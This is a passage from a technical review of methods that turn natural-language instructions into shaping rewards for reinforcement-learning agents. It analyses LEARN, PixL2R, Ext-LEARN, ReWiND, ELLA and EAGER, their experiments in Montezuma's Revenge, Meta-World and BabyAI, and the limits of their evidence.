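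| 14: "go down the rope and to the bottom" | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 14: "jump once and climb down the stick" | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In task 4, down is the only action without a clearly negative coefficient. Its coefficient is close to zero, so the reward seems to have helped mainly by discouraging the other actions, which is still valuable when an agent has to find one useful action among many. The pattern was almost the same for the other two descriptions of this task, including one that spelled ladder as "lader".

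Task 6 requires the agent to go left and then down a ladder. Two of its descriptions mention both parts, and for these the prediction rose with both left and down. For "Move to the left and go under the skulls", which omits the ladder, down had the most strongly negative coefficient of all the actions, so the shaping reward discouraged a step the agent needed. The agent learned significantly faster with the two complete descriptions than without language, but not with the incomplete one.

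A person who passed under the skulls and found a ladder would probably try it. LEARN cannot make that inference because it has no information about the ladder and learned from its training data that an instruction saying only "left" usually doesn't involve moving down. Learning with the incomplete description was still not significantly slower than learning without language. The agent received the task reward whenever it happened to climb down and reach the goal, which may have been enough to offset the misleading language-based reward.

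Task 14 is the only task where language made learning significantly slower. For the instruction "Jump once then down", LEARN's prediction rose with down, as it should, but it rose just as much with left, which the instruction doesn't mention, and hardly at all with jump. Goyal and colleagues found that LEARN's grounding of "jump" was unreliable in general and suggest two reasons. Players usually jump while moving left or right, so the same clips also contain a lot of ordinary left and right movement. People also write "jump" for three different actions, the plain jump, jump-left and jump-right.

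This can't fully explain task 14, because "go down the rope and to the bottom" doesn't contain the word "jump". Its coefficients match the instruction even less closely, with 0.56 for right and 0.54 for left but only 0.33 for down. The word "rope" may have caused this mismatch, if players in the training clips mostly reached ropes by moving sideways. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the shares in a vector always add up to 1, so they aren't independent, and the coefficients show which actions rose and fell together with the prediction during training without separating the effect of each.

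The word "once", which appears in two of the three descriptions, poses another difficulty. A single jump makes up 10% of the actions in a run of ten steps but 1% in a run of a hundred. Because jumping once has no fixed frequency, the network could not have learned the word properly from any amount of data.

### What action counts leave out

LEARN also discards the order of actions. The ten actions in the worked example can be arranged in 5,040 different orders, and LEARN gives all of them the same final potential. An agent told to "go left and then go down the ladder" therefore gets the same final potential if it goes down the ladder first. Timing is lost too, since jumping a second too early can be fatal in this game but doesn't change the count of jumps.

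LEARN's action vectors also don't record where an action took place or what it achieved. An agent that walks left across a room has the same vector as one that presses left against a wall, so the second earns a false positive reward, a shaping reward for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about "jump over the skull while going to the left". The agent can earn the reward for this instruction by jumping and going left anywhere in the room, with no skull nearby. Instructions such as "go towards the ladder" and "avoid the skulls" are a bigger problem because they don't name an action, and the right button depends on where the ladder or the skull is.

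The method helped on 11 tasks despite these limits. Goyal and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. A ladder is for going up or down, so a network that has linked the word "ladder" to those two actions has most of what it needs without being able to recognise a ladder.

LEARN also benefited from fixed tasks. Each task began and ended in the same places in every episode, so a mixture of actions that worked in one episode was a good guide to the next. If the ladder could be on either side of the room, "go to the ladder" would require moving left in one episode and right in another, and no single action-frequency vector would match the instruction in both. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, note that a fixed layout reveals little about how well the method generalises, and they tested LEARN again in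 grid worlds where the objects move between episodes.

LEARN handles one instruction at a time and can't detect when the agent has finished it. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding a separate module that detects when an instruction is complete and switches to the next one. LEARN could then follow a list of instructions, as Kaplan's agent did. The list would divide a long route into short passages like the 15 tasks, and LEARN would give rewards within each passage, where Kaplan's system gave none. However, the combined system would need a reliable completion detector, which LEARN alone does not.

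Finally, LEARN can only compute action frequencies if the agent chooses from a fixed set of separate actions. A robot arm's motors can take any value within a range, so the arm may never repeat a movement exactly. Goyal lists this as a limitation of LEARN, along with the loss of order and the lack of information about the state, and considers the last one the most important.

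## PixL2R and Ext-LEARN: rewards computed from images

*PixL2R* (Pixels and Language to Reward; Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) computes the shaping reward from camera images instead of action counts. It is a relatedness model like LEARN, but Goyal and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm, where LEARN could not have worked. Each action of the arm consists of four continuous values, three for the gripper's movement and one for its force, so there are no separate actions to count. The objects also change places from scene to scene, and Goyal and colleagues point out that people usually describe such tasks by naming the object.

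### Scenes, videos and descriptions

The tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks with everyday objects such as a faucet, a window and a coffee machine. Goyal and colleagues chose 13 tasks involving nine objects, four of which have more than one task, such as opening and closing the window. Meta-World scenes normally have one object on the table, but the researchers added others at random positions until a new one would have been too close to an object already there. They made 100 scenes for each task, 1,300 in all. With several objects on the table and only a sparse reward, an agent may have to try each object before it finds the one its task involves.

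To get videos of success, they trained a separate PPO agent in every scene using Meta-World's own *dense reward*, a hand-designed reward that the agent receives at most steps, for example for moving the gripper closer to the object. They recorded one successful attempt per scene, with a median length of 131 frames. As in Kaplan's experiment, the training data therefore came from hand-written code that could already have guided the agent. Human demonstrations could replace these videos, but the experiments used none.

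Mechanical Turk workers wrote 520 descriptions, about 40 per task. Most mention only the object the arm handles, so each could serve for all 100 scenes of its task. The simulated objects are crude coloured shapes. The workers had a chart that matched the shapes with pictures of real objects, but some still described the shapes, writing "Push down the red block" for the toaster's handle. Some descriptions fit more than one task. The published examples include "Push the green button" for one task and "push in the green button" for a different task, which involves the coffee maker. For a task with a door, they include both "Close the door" and "Open the door".

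### From three cameras to one score

PixL2R uses three cameras because the arm can block the view of one and different situations can look alike from a single angle. For each camera, a convolutional network (a standard network for images) turns every frame into a list of numbers. The system joins the three lists from each time step and feeds the results in order into an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a memory at each step. A second LSTM processes the words of the description, and further layers combine the outputs of the two LSTMs into a score between −1 and 1. The network starts without any training in English, so it has to learn what the words refer to from about 1,000 training videos and their descriptions.

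The agent needs rewards long before it finishes a task, so the network also has to score unfinished attempts. Goyal and colleagues cut each training video off at a random frame. At first they kept LEARN's two labels, RELATED and UNRELATED. But when the arm has barely moved, it could still be heading for any object on the table, so neither label is clearly right. In preliminary tests, a network trained on both complete and cut-off videos judged complete videos less accurately than a network trained only on complete ones.

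They replaced the labels with a target that grows as the video goes on:

target = s · l/L,

where L is the length of the full video, l is the length of the part the network receives, and s is 1 if the description matches and −1 if it doesn't. After 13 frames of a 130-frame video, the target is 0.1 for a matching description and −0.1 for a mismatched one. Training minimises the squared error. A prediction of −0.1 instead of 0.1 adds only 0.04 to the error, whereas −1 instead of 1 at the end of the video adds 4. The network can therefore stay close to zero until the arm's behaviour shows which object it is going to handle.

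During the agent's training, this score is computed from everything the cameras have recorded so far in the episode and used as the potential. As with LEARN, the agent's shaping reward is the discounted change in the score.

### Why the named object has to be on the table

Suppose a button and a faucet are on the table, and the video shows the arm pressing the button. A randomly chosen mismatched description would often name something that isn't there, such as a window. The network could get many answers right by checking whether the named object is present, without using the arm's movements. Such a network would be almost useless for reward shaping. The objects stay on the table for the whole episode, so the score would hardly change, and the agent would receive almost no shaping reward whatever it did.

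Goyal and colleagues avoid this by taking the mismatched description from another object in the same scene, in this example "turn on the faucet". Both objects are present, so the network has to identify which one the arm is handling. They take the description from any of the other 12 tasks only when the table has a single object.

This rule produces few training examples that contrast opposite actions. In scenes with several objects, a video of the arm opening a window never appears with "close the window" as a mismatch, because the mismatched description always belongs to a different object. That pairing can occur only in scenes with a single object, and even there "close the window" belongs to just one of the 12 other tasks.

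### Sixteen scenes out of 39

Goyal and colleagues set aside three scenes and three descriptions per task for testing, which gave 39 scenes. In each scene, they first trained 15 agents with the sparse reward and 15 with the dense reward, for 500,000 steps each. The agents with the dense reward succeeded significantly more often in 16 scenes, so they used only those 16 in all further comparisons. They reason that the other 23 were probably either easy enough to learn from the sparse reward or too hard to learn in 500,000 steps even with the dense one.

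This is a sensible way to test whether language can replace a hand-designed reward, but it means the averages come only from scenes where extra reward was already known to help. They don't show how much language would help in a typical scene, or whether it would slow learning in some of the excluded scenes, as LEARN did in one of its 15 tasks.

The selection of scenes may also have distorted the baselines. The description of the experiment suggests that the runs used to choose the scenes also served as the baselines. If so, some scenes were probably chosen because their sparse-reward agents were unlucky or their dense-reward agents were lucky. This would make language look better compared with the sparse reward and worse compared with the dense one.

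Language helped in both comparisons. Adding it to the sparse reward significantly increased the number of successes (p = 0.007, meaning that a useless reward would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time). Adding it to the dense reward raised the mean number of successes by 60%, from 79.4 to 126.9 (p = 0.034). Before testing for significance, PixL2R rescaled the counts within each scene so that the easiest scenes could not dominate, as they did in LEARN's average. The agents were still unreliable. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so each agent had at least 1,000 attempts, and 126.9 successes are a success rate of at most 13% over all of training.

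The improvement over the dense reward is the more surprising result, since that reward already guides the arm to the right object. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Meta-World's rewards are imperfectly tuned. Yun (2020), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Natural Language Reward Shaping Models to Spatial Relations*, gives a more specific reason. The rewards were meant for a table with one object, and parts of them depend only on the distance to the target and ignore obstacles. PixL2R had trained on videos of agents that succeeded on crowded tables, so some of the gain may come from those videos and not from the sentences.

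### How much language the model used

To find out which parts of PixL2R mattered, Goyal and colleagues removed or simplified one part at a time and trained new agents, always with the dense reward as well:

| Shaping reward added to the dense reward | Mean successes | p, compared with dense reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | – |
| Full PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| Word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
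| Only the latest frame | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| RELATED/UNRELATED labels | 102.0 | 0.64 |
| One camera | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| Frame order ignored | 78.4 | 0.96 |

Ignoring word order did no harm. Unlike many of the sentences in Kaplan's Breakout test, most PixL2R descriptions name a single object, so a few keywords are enough.

A separate analysis of individual words supports this. It measured how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each word's embedding, scaled so that the most influential word in each sentence scores 1. In "push the green button", "green" scored 1.00 and "button" 0.94, but "push" only 0.53. In "pull down the lever on the toaster", "pull" scored 0.16, about the same as the first "the". Verbs mattered more for the faucet and the window, which each allow two actions. In "open the window", for example, "open" scored 0.83. These scores don't show that the network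 could reliably tell opening from closing, because they measure a word's influence rather than the network's accuracy.

In effect, the sentence picks one of 13 tasks. A task number could do the same, but none of the variants used one, so the experiments don't show that the agent gained anything from language beyond knowing which task it had. The practical benefit is that a person can choose the task in ordinary words. The test descriptions were not in the training data, but the training set contained 248 of the 264 different words in the whole collection.

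The gain disappeared when the network averaged the frames without regard to order, but a version with only the latest frame did at least as well as the full model. Goyal and colleagues explain the loss by saying that unordered frames don't show which way the arm is moving, but a single frame doesn't show that either. A more likely explanation is that averaging hides where the arm is now. As with LEARN's action counts, each new frame changes the average less than the one before, so the score responds more and more slowly.

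The smaller differences in the table are less certain. The p-values compare each version with the dense reward alone, not with the full model, so they don't establish that three cameras are better than one or that the growing target is better than the two labels. Each version's results also depend on a single reward network, chosen from a small batch because it did best on the validation data, and another batch might have changed the ranking.

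Yun tested the language more directly, using scenes with two objects of the same kind. The descriptions had to say which one was meant, as in "push the left button" or "push the button near the door". PixL2R's rewards worked about as well as the dense reward and much better than the sparse one. But so did those of a version trained without any descriptions containing "left" or "right", and that version did slightly better than one with extra training on descriptions of this kind.

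This doesn't show that PixL2R learned what "left" means. A reward that draws the arm to either button already narrows the search to two objects, and the agent can then use the task reward to find the correct one. Yun also suspects that the scenes were too easy. He had discarded any scene that an agent with the dense reward couldn't master, which may have left mostly targets near the front of the table and away from other objects. The method did less well in harder environments, and in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* a simplified PixL2R did worse than PPO without language.

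### Ext-LEARN: images in Montezuma's Revenge

Cao and colleagues' system, Ext-LEARN, uses images from the game on which LEARN was trained. It keeps LEARN's clips and descriptions but replaces the action counts with 15 evenly spaced frames from each three-second clip. A ready-made image network encodes the frames, and BERT, a language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence, encodes the description. Both stay fixed while the later layers are trained. These layers include two *transformers*, networks that relate the items in a sequence to one another, with one for the frames and one for the words. A final network predicts whether the frames match the description.

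In principle, this addresses Cao's objection that LEARN ignores what is on the screen. The mismatched descriptions make the network's task harder, because they come from other parts of the same recording and often mention the same kinds of objects. Some probably fit the clip anyway, since "go left" applies to many moments in one recording. Ext-LEARN classified 67% of pairs correctly. Half of its pairs were matches, so guessing would have got 50% right. LEARN classified about 82% correctly, but the two accuracies aren't directly comparable because some of LEARN's mismatches used random action counts, which may have been easier to spot.

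On the 15 tasks, agents with Ext-LEARN's rewards averaged about 1,760 successes in 500,000 steps, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN and 800 to 850 without language. The Ext-LEARN agents reached LEARN's final total after about 420,000 steps, which Cao and colleagues describe as a 15% speed-up.

This is weak evidence that images helped. The LEARN figures come from the 2019 experiments, so differences in code or settings could explain some of the gap, and there are no significance tests. The setup is also unclear. One passage gives 12,000 training pairs and another gives 160,000, and the results refer to 10 test sets although there were 15 tasks.

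Most of the gain may also come from a single easy task. On task 4, successes rose from about 12,000 to 14,000. This adds about 133 to the average over 15 tasks, which is at least half of the total improvement over LEARN. On the harder task 6, successes rose from about 90 to 120, with large differences between runs. Ext-LEARN also changed the image input, the language encoder and the choice of mismatched descriptions at once, so even a reliable improvement would not show which change was responsible.

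### Learning what failure looks like

PixL2R's training videos all show an agent succeeding, though in the mismatched examples it succeeds at a different task. An agent that has just started to learn mostly fails, but the videos include no failures, such as an arm that reaches the right object and then drops it. Goyal and colleagues suggest training the network further on the agent's own attempts.

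*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gets examples of failure more easily, by playing parts of successful videos backwards. Stopping a video of a robot picking up a cup as the gripper closes, then reversing the last few frames, makes the robot seem to drop the cup. The reward model's target falls during the reversed frames. Otherwise, much like PixL2R's target, it rises from 0 to 1 when the description matches the video and stays at 0 when it doesn't.

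Zhang and colleagues also mark only the first frame's position, because a network that receives the position of every frame can estimate progress from how far into the video it is, whatever the robot is doing. PixL2R's full model could have used a similar shortcut by counting frames, but a version that received only the latest frame, and so couldn't count them, did just as well. Counting was therefore probably not what made the rewards useful.

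ReWiND needed only five demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks, because it starts from pretrained image and language encoders and trains on a large collection of other robot recordings. Its test was harder than PixL2R's, with 17 tasks that required new movements, such as closing a door after training on opening one. Zhang and colleagues report that it did twice as well as earlier methods in simulation. This result can't be compared with PixL2R's 60%, because ReWiND's agents also trained on the demonstrations before they began the new tasks, while PixL2R's agents started from scratch.

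## ELLA: bonuses for completing relevant subtasks

To put a red ball next to a blue box, an agent has to go to the red ball and then to the blue box. An agent that acts at random will reach one of these objects far more often than it will complete the whole instruction, so it would get a reward for reaching either one much sooner. ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction), by Mirchandani and colleagues, therefore gives the agent a *subtask bonus*, a fixed reward for completing a smaller instruction that helps with the main one.

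Kaplan's agent also earned bonuses for smaller instructions, but a person had to list them in order for every room. ELLA starts with only a general family of subtasks, such as "go to" followed by any object. During training, it learns which of these subtasks help with which goal.

### Goals in a grid world

The experiments used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds made for studying how many attempts an agent needs to learn to follow instructions. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) describes small rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. The agent can turn, step forward, pick things up, put them down and open doors. It sees only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it, each encoded as three numbers rather than as an image. The objects change positions between episodes.

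The goals are sentences from a small artificial grammar, which combines four kinds of instruction (go to, pick up, open, and put next to) and allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ different sentences. They read as ordinary English, without the spelling mistakes and unexpected synonyms in LEARN's descriptions. They can still be incomplete. For example, "Open the yellow door" leaves out that the door is locked and that the yellow key is somewhere in the room.

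The task reward is sparse. An agent that completes the goal after n of the n_max steps it is allowed receives

1 − 0.9 · n/n_max,

and an agent that runs out of steps receives nothing. A quick success is therefore worth almost 1 and a last-minute one 0.1.

Even simple goals take many episodes to learn under this reward. In a single room with distracting objects, PPO needed about 1 million episodes to complete "go to" instructions 99% of the time, and 2.2 to 2.7 million for "put next to". A hand-written program that comes with BabyAI completes the same "put next to" goals in about 12 steps on average.

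Some of this inefficiency comes from the agent's network rather than the reward. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three minor changes to the network and reduced the practice the agent needed by up to a factor of three. The speed-up from reward shaping therefore depends partly on how quickly the agent learns without it.

### Two classifiers and a bonus

ELLA uses one classifier to detect when the agent has completed a subtask and another to predict whether that subtask helps with the current goal.

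The *termination classifier* takes the current state and a subtask, such as "go to the red ball", and predicts whether the agent has just completed it. Mirchandani and colleagues trained it before the agent started learning, on 15,000 labelled examples for each family of subtasks. The examples came from BabyAI's hand-written program, so code that could recognise a completed subtask already existed, as in Kaplan's and Waytowich's experiments.

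The *relevance classifier* takes two sentences, the goal and a subtask, and predicts whether the subtask is relevant to the goal. It doesn't use the state. ELLA collects the classifier's training data from the agent's own successes, so nobody has to label it.

At every step, ELLA checks all the subtasks in the family. The shaping reward is

F = λ if the agent has just completed a relevant subtask for the first time in this episode, and 0 otherwise.

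Each subtask earns a bonus only once per episode, so the agent cannot collect bonuses repeatedly by circling an object, as the bicycle agent did. If several subtasks end at the same step, the agent gets only one λ. Mirchandani and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 20, so that the reward for success was between 2 and 20, and set λ to 0.25 or 0.5. They chose these values so that an agent could not get more reward by collecting bonuses than by reaching the goal. When an agent does reach the goal, ELLA subtracts its bonuses at the last step.

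### Learning which subtasks matter

For every goal, ELLA keeps a list of subtasks that may be relevant. Whenever the agent completes the goal, ELLA removes the subtasks that the agent did not complete in that episode. The list is thus the intersection of the subtasks completed in all successful episodes so far.

Suppose the goal is "put the red ball next to the blue box", and the agent succeeds three times, passing some other objects on the way:

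| Successful episode | Objects the agent went to | "Go to" subtasks left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| First | red ball, blue box, green key, yellow ball | red ball, blue box, green key, yellow ball |
| Second | red ball, blue box, green key | red ball, blue box, green key |
| Third | red ball, blue box, grey ball | red ball, blue box |

The agent cannot succeed without going to the red ball and the blue box, so these two stay on the list. The others drop off the list because the agent reaches them only by accident. If it passes the green key in one successful episode out of ten, the chance that it passes the key in all of three particular successful episodes is one in a thousand.

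ELLA periodically trains the relevance classifier on these lists, and the classifier decides which subtasks earn a bonus. This lets ELLA apply what it has learned from one goal to another. After training on enough lists in which the two objects named in the goal are the ones that matter, the classifier can predict that "go to the grey key" is relevant to "put the grey key next to the green ball", even if the agent has never completed that goal.

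At the start, ELLA treats every subtask as relevant to every goal, so the agent earns a bonus for going to any object. This teaches it to move around and reach objects, and some of those visits will lead to a success from which ELLA can learn. If no subtask counted as relevant at first, the agent would get no bonuses until its first success, which the bonuses are supposed to help it reach.

The intersection can also end up empty if the termination classifier fails to detect that the agent went to the red ball and the blue box, and if the agent passed none of the other objects on the list. ELLA then replaces the list with the subtasks from the latest successful episode and starts narrowing it down again.

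A single missed detection permanently removes a useful subtask from the list, unless the list later becomes empty. If the termination classifier misses the visit to the red ball in 1% of successful episodes, the chance that "go to the red ball" is still on the list after 100 successes is about 37%. Training one classifier on many lists should reduce the effect of these errors, since most of the other lists will still contain the right objects.

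The method also depends on the agent succeeding occasionally. In most of the tasks in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022), random exploration never reached the goal, so a relevance classifier would have had no successes to learn from and ELLA would have kept rewarding every subtask. The paper tested a similar reward, a fixed amount for every event that the environment described in words. Agents trained with it did worse than agents with no shaping reward, because they kept returning to easy events such as reaching the nearest door.

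That test was probably harsher than ELLA's own rule would be. Returning to the same door benefits an agent only if it is rewarded each time, and ELLA rewards each subtask once per episode. The basic objection still holds, though, because only 6 to 12 of the 652 event descriptions in BabyAI's grammar were needed for any of those tasks. An agent rewarded for all 652 would spend most of its effort on things that don't help.

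### Results in six environments

Mirchandani and colleagues trained PPO agents with ELLA's bonuses, LEARN's rewards, or the task reward alone. They did three training runs per method in each of six environments. "Room" environments have a single room, and "Maze" environments have two rooms connected by a door.

| Environment | Example of a goal | Subtasks that earn a bonus | Effect of ELLA on learning speed |
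|---|---|---|---|
| PutNext-Room | put the red ball next to the green key | go to | faster |
| PutNext-Maze | the same, across two rooms | go to | faster, with a larger relative gain |
| Unlock-Maze | open the yellow door (locked) | pick up | faster |
| Open&Pick-Maze | open the yellow door and pick up the blue box | go to, open | faster |
| Combo-Maze | open the green door | go to | no gain |
| Sequence-Maze | pick up a purple key, then put a grey box beside a red one | go to | marginal gain |

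The two PutNext environments differ mainly in how sparse the task reward is. In the two-room environment, the objects are further apart and an agent acting at random rarely brings them together, so a bonus for reaching the right object saves more searching.

Unlock is hard for a different reason. The agent cannot open the door until it is holding the right key, however well it explores, and the goal doesn't mention a key. ELLA's bonuses for picking things up make the agent likely to try keys. Every successful episode must include picking up the key of the door's colour, so ELLA quickly finds this subtask by intersecting the subtasks completed in successful episodes. This is the clearest case in which ELLA learns something the goal leaves out. LEARN could not do this in Montezuma's Revenge, where it discouraged climbing down because the instruction omitted the ladder.

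In Open&Pick, the example goal in the table has three subtasks: going to the yellow door, opening it and going to the blue box. Longer goals make it harder to learn which subtasks are relevant, but ELLA still sped up learning.

In Combo, which mixes goals to open something, pick something up or put one thing next to another, the bonuses brought no gain but did no harm. Mirchandani and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to the similarity between the subtasks and the goals. Once the agent has reached a door, it needs only one more action to open it, so the task reward is about as easy to find as the bonus. This explanation fits the goals to open or pick up an object, but the same bonuses helped with "put next to" goals in the PutNext environments. The published results average over all the goals, so they could hide a gain on the harder ones.

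### Why repetition matters

Sequence joins two instructions that the agent must carry out in the right order. It has more than 1.5 million possible goals, while the other environments have between 300 and 1,500. The number of goals matters because ELLA can narrow down a goal's list only when the agent completes the same goal again.

As a rough estimate, suppose an episode takes 100 steps on average. The results for PutNext-Maze cover about 200 million steps, or 2 million episodes, so each of its roughly 1,400 goals would come up about 1,400 times. The results for Sequence cover about 80 million steps, or 800,000 episodes. If all 1.5 million Sequence goals were equally likely, only about one in ten would come up more than once, and the agent would fail many of those attempts.

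Most lists in Sequence therefore come from a single success and contain whatever the agent did along the way. Mirchandani and colleagues tracked the lists during training. In PutNext-Maze, the lists became shorter and the relevance classifier became very accurate. In Sequence, the lists grew longer and the classifier was less accurate. The agent still earned bonuses, but increasingly for completing subtasks whether or not its goal required them.

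In *EAGER*, Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022) ran ELLA's published code on a similar Sequence task for about eight times as long. After 650 million steps, the agent still succeeded mostly on goals without a "put next to" instruction, which made up about half of all goals. Carta and colleagues give a similar explanation, that ELLA learns to break down the harder goals from successful episodes, and the agent had too few successes on those goals.

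Each method was run only three times, so the smaller differences are uncertain, and the marginal gain in Sequence could easily be luck. The gains in PutNext and Unlock are better supported because they fit a pattern in which ELLA helped most where the task reward was hardest to find and the same goals came up often.

### LEARN without a fixed layout

LEARN did poorly in BabyAI, probably because it rewards a certain mix of actions. The objects in BabyAI move between episodes, so the mix that leads to the red ball changes too.

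The counts also don't distinguish between objects. Putting the red ball next to the blue box takes much the same actions as putting the grey key next to the green ball. LEARN might associate "put next to" goals with picking something up, but it cannot reward the agent for picking up the right object.

LEARN had a further advantage in its original experiment, where the sentences described how to complete a task that the agent otherwise knew nothing about. In BabyAI, the sentence gives only the goal, and the plain PPO agent already receives it as an input, so LEARN's reward could add little information.

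The comparison fairly shows that action counts are not enough when the layout changes. It is much weaker evidence that subtask bonuses are better than relatedness models in general, because ELLA could use the state and a person had picked a suitable family of subtasks for each environment. PixL2R, which Goyal and colleagues had published a year earlier, was designed for objects that change places and would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison also lacked an agent whose bonuses came directly from BabyAI's own code, which can check exactly whether an instruction has been carried out. Including one would have shown how much performance ELLA loses because of its classifiers' mistakes.

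### RIDE, a reward without language

Mirchandani and colleagues also ran RIDE, a method that uses no language. RIDE rewards the agent for actions, such as opening a door or moving an object, that cause large changes in a learned summary of the environment's state. It doesn't need labelled examples or a choice of subtasks, but it can't distinguish the yellow key from any other key.

Mirchandani and colleagues argue that RIDE and ELLA can work together because RIDE rewards large changes and ELLA rewards relevant ones, and they tested the sum of both rewards. RIDE worked best with a weight of 0.5 on its own but 0.05 when combined with ELLA. Carta and colleagues later used the weight of 0.05 to add RIDE to their own language-based reward. This combination did better than either part in a two-room Unlock task and worse in two PutNext tasks, so the right weight for one task may be wrong for another.

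When they reran the older methods on Unlock for comparison, the average task reward at the end of training was 0.8765 with ELLA, 0.8761 with RIDE and 0.8747 with PPO alone. If all three agents always succeeded, ELLA's lead over plain PPO would be 0.2% of the allowed steps. The lead is also smaller than the spread between PPO's own runs. In this task, ELLA's bonuses could reduce the training needed but did not lead to a noticeably better final policy.

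### The cost of labelled examples

ELLA's main drawback is that its termination classifier needs labeled examples. BabyAI's program generates the labels automatically, but in most other settings a person would have to provide them. The experiments used 15,000 examples per family of subtasks, more than twice the number of descriptions that Goyal and colleagues collected for LEARN. Mirchandani and colleagues consider this less demanding than LEARN's requirement for full demonstrations, but they acknowledge that ELLA is less practical where examples are expensive to collect.

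The classifier has to be accurate because it runs at every step. If it wrongly reported a subtask as complete in a third of the states, and these errors were independent, the chance of ten steps without a false report would be below 2%. The agent would collect most of its bonuses within a few steps whatever it did, so the bonuses would not guide its learning. The false reports would also fill the lists of relevant subtasks with subtasks the agent never completed.

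Even a good classifier makes some of these mistakes. If the chance of a false positive is 1% at each step, a 100-step episode has a 63% chance of containing at least one for any given subtask. A classifier that is highly accurate on individual states can therefore still give many false positive rewards.

BabyAI also makes the classifier's task easier, because a red ball always has the same code. With camera images, the classifier would probably need more examples, unless it started from a network that already recognised the objects.

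### Choosing the subtasks

ELLA also relies on a person to choose the family of subtasks. In Combo, a reasonable choice turned out to be useless. Unlock would have been a poor test of ELLA if the only bonuses were for "go to" subtasks, since walking up to a key doesn't open the door.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, leave this choice to a language model. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent needs a key to get through a door, the model proposes several lists of subgoals. The system trains an agent with each list and keeps the list that produces the highest average return. A vision-language model then identifies the current subgoal from the image, and the reward at each step depends on that subgoal. The agent doesn't have to succeed by chance before it gets a sensible list, but testing the lists requires extra training.

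The best list had three entries: pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal. A list of five, which added going to the key and going to the door, led to slower learning and lower returns. ELLA's results in PutNext, where "go to" subtasks were the useful ones, might suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that an agent walking to a key looks much like an agent about to pick it up, so the vision-language model may confuse the two subgoals, in which case listing both gives the agent no extra guidance.

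ELLA also ignores the order of subtasks. Whether a subtask counts as relevant to a goal doesn't depend on what the agent has done so far. If the goal is to pick up a purple key and then move a grey box beside a red one, the agent gets the same bonus if it goes to the grey box first. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest extending the relevance classifier to cover order.

*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) lets the relevant text change during a game. Its agent fights monsters in a grid world and has a document that explains how to win. Every ten steps, one part of the system selects the sentence that best fits the current state, and another part chooses actions using that sentence as input. With one monster, naturally worded task descriptions and shuffled sentences, the agent won 79% of its games, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. With two monsters, it won 29%, compared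 with 24%. Selecting a new sentence at every step made the results noticeably worse, so the agent seems to benefit from following the same sentence for several steps.

EAGER, by Carta and colleagues, is the most direct successor to ELLA. It keeps the bonuses but derives the subtasks from the words of the goal.

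## EAGER: rewarding behaviour that answers questions about the goal

Carta and colleagues designed EAGER to remove ELLA's requirement that someone pick a family of subtasks. The system blanks out one word of the goal at a time, and a neural network tries to fill the gap using the rest of the sentence and what the agent has done so far. If the goal is "put the red ball next to the blue box" and the network correctly fills in "red", the agent has probably done something with the red ball, so it earns a bonus.

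The idea comes from software that grades summaries. A good summary contains enough information to answer questions about the original text, so a program can write questions from the text and try to answer them from the summary. EAGER treats the goal as the text and the agent's trajectory as the summary.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, had already used a similar reward for an agent that follows written directions through buildings. They trained a network on human demonstrations to estimate the probability of the whole instruction given the agent's path, and gave the agent a higher reward when that probability was higher. An agent that followed the directions but stopped slightly short could receive more reward than one that reached the destination by a random route. This reward depends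 on the whole path and the whole instruction, whereas EAGER can reward the agent during an episode, word by word.

### Four questions from one goal

EAGER masks only nouns and adjectives, which ordinary language software can find automatically. The example goal has four of them:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Put the ___ ball next to the blue box | red |
| Put the red ___ next to the blue box | ball |
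| Put the red ball next to the ___ box | blue |
| Put the red ball next to the blue ___ | box |

At every step, the network gives a probability to each possible answer, including "no answer". If the most probable answer to a question is the correct word, the agent earns

F = λ · p,

where p is the probability of that answer. EAGER then removes the question from the list, so the agent can't earn the same bonus twice. If the network answers several questions correctly in one step, the bonuses add up.

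For this kind of goal in a single room, Carta and colleagues set λ to 2.4. Suppose the agent picks up the red ball, and the network then answers "red" with probability 0.8 and "ball" with probability 0.9. The agent receives a bonus of 2.4 × (0.8 + 0.9) = 4.08. It then carries the ball to the blue box, and the network answers "blue" and "box" with probability 0.95 each, which adds 4.56. As in ELLA, the system subtracts the bonuses if the agent reaches the goal, and λ stays below a limit meant to prevent failure from yielding more reward than success.

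### Training the network that fills the gaps

Carta and colleagues used BabyAI's hand-written program to generate 7,500 successful trajectories for each of four kinds of goal: opening a door, picking something up, putting one thing next to another, and doing two of these in sequence. Nobody had to label the trajectories, because the questions and answers come from the goal.

The program takes efficient routes, but an agent that has just started learning wanders. A network trained only on efficient routes would too often return "no answer" for the agent's attempts, and the agent would earn nothing. Carta and colleagues therefore made the program act at random some of the time. They left 45% of its attempts unchanged, gave each action a 10% chance of being random in another 35%, and raised that chance to 40% or 80% in the remaining 20%. They kept only the attempts that still succeeded. Agents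 learned faster with a network trained on these noisy attempts, both on "put next to" goals and on sequences.

The network also has to avoid giving correct answers that don't depend on the agent's behaviour. If the only ball in the room is red, "red" is the obvious answer before the agent has moved. Even blind guessing would often succeed, because EAGER repeats every open question at each step and a wrong answer carries no penalty. With six colours and an independent guess each time, the chance of guessing the right colour at least once in ten steps is about 84%.

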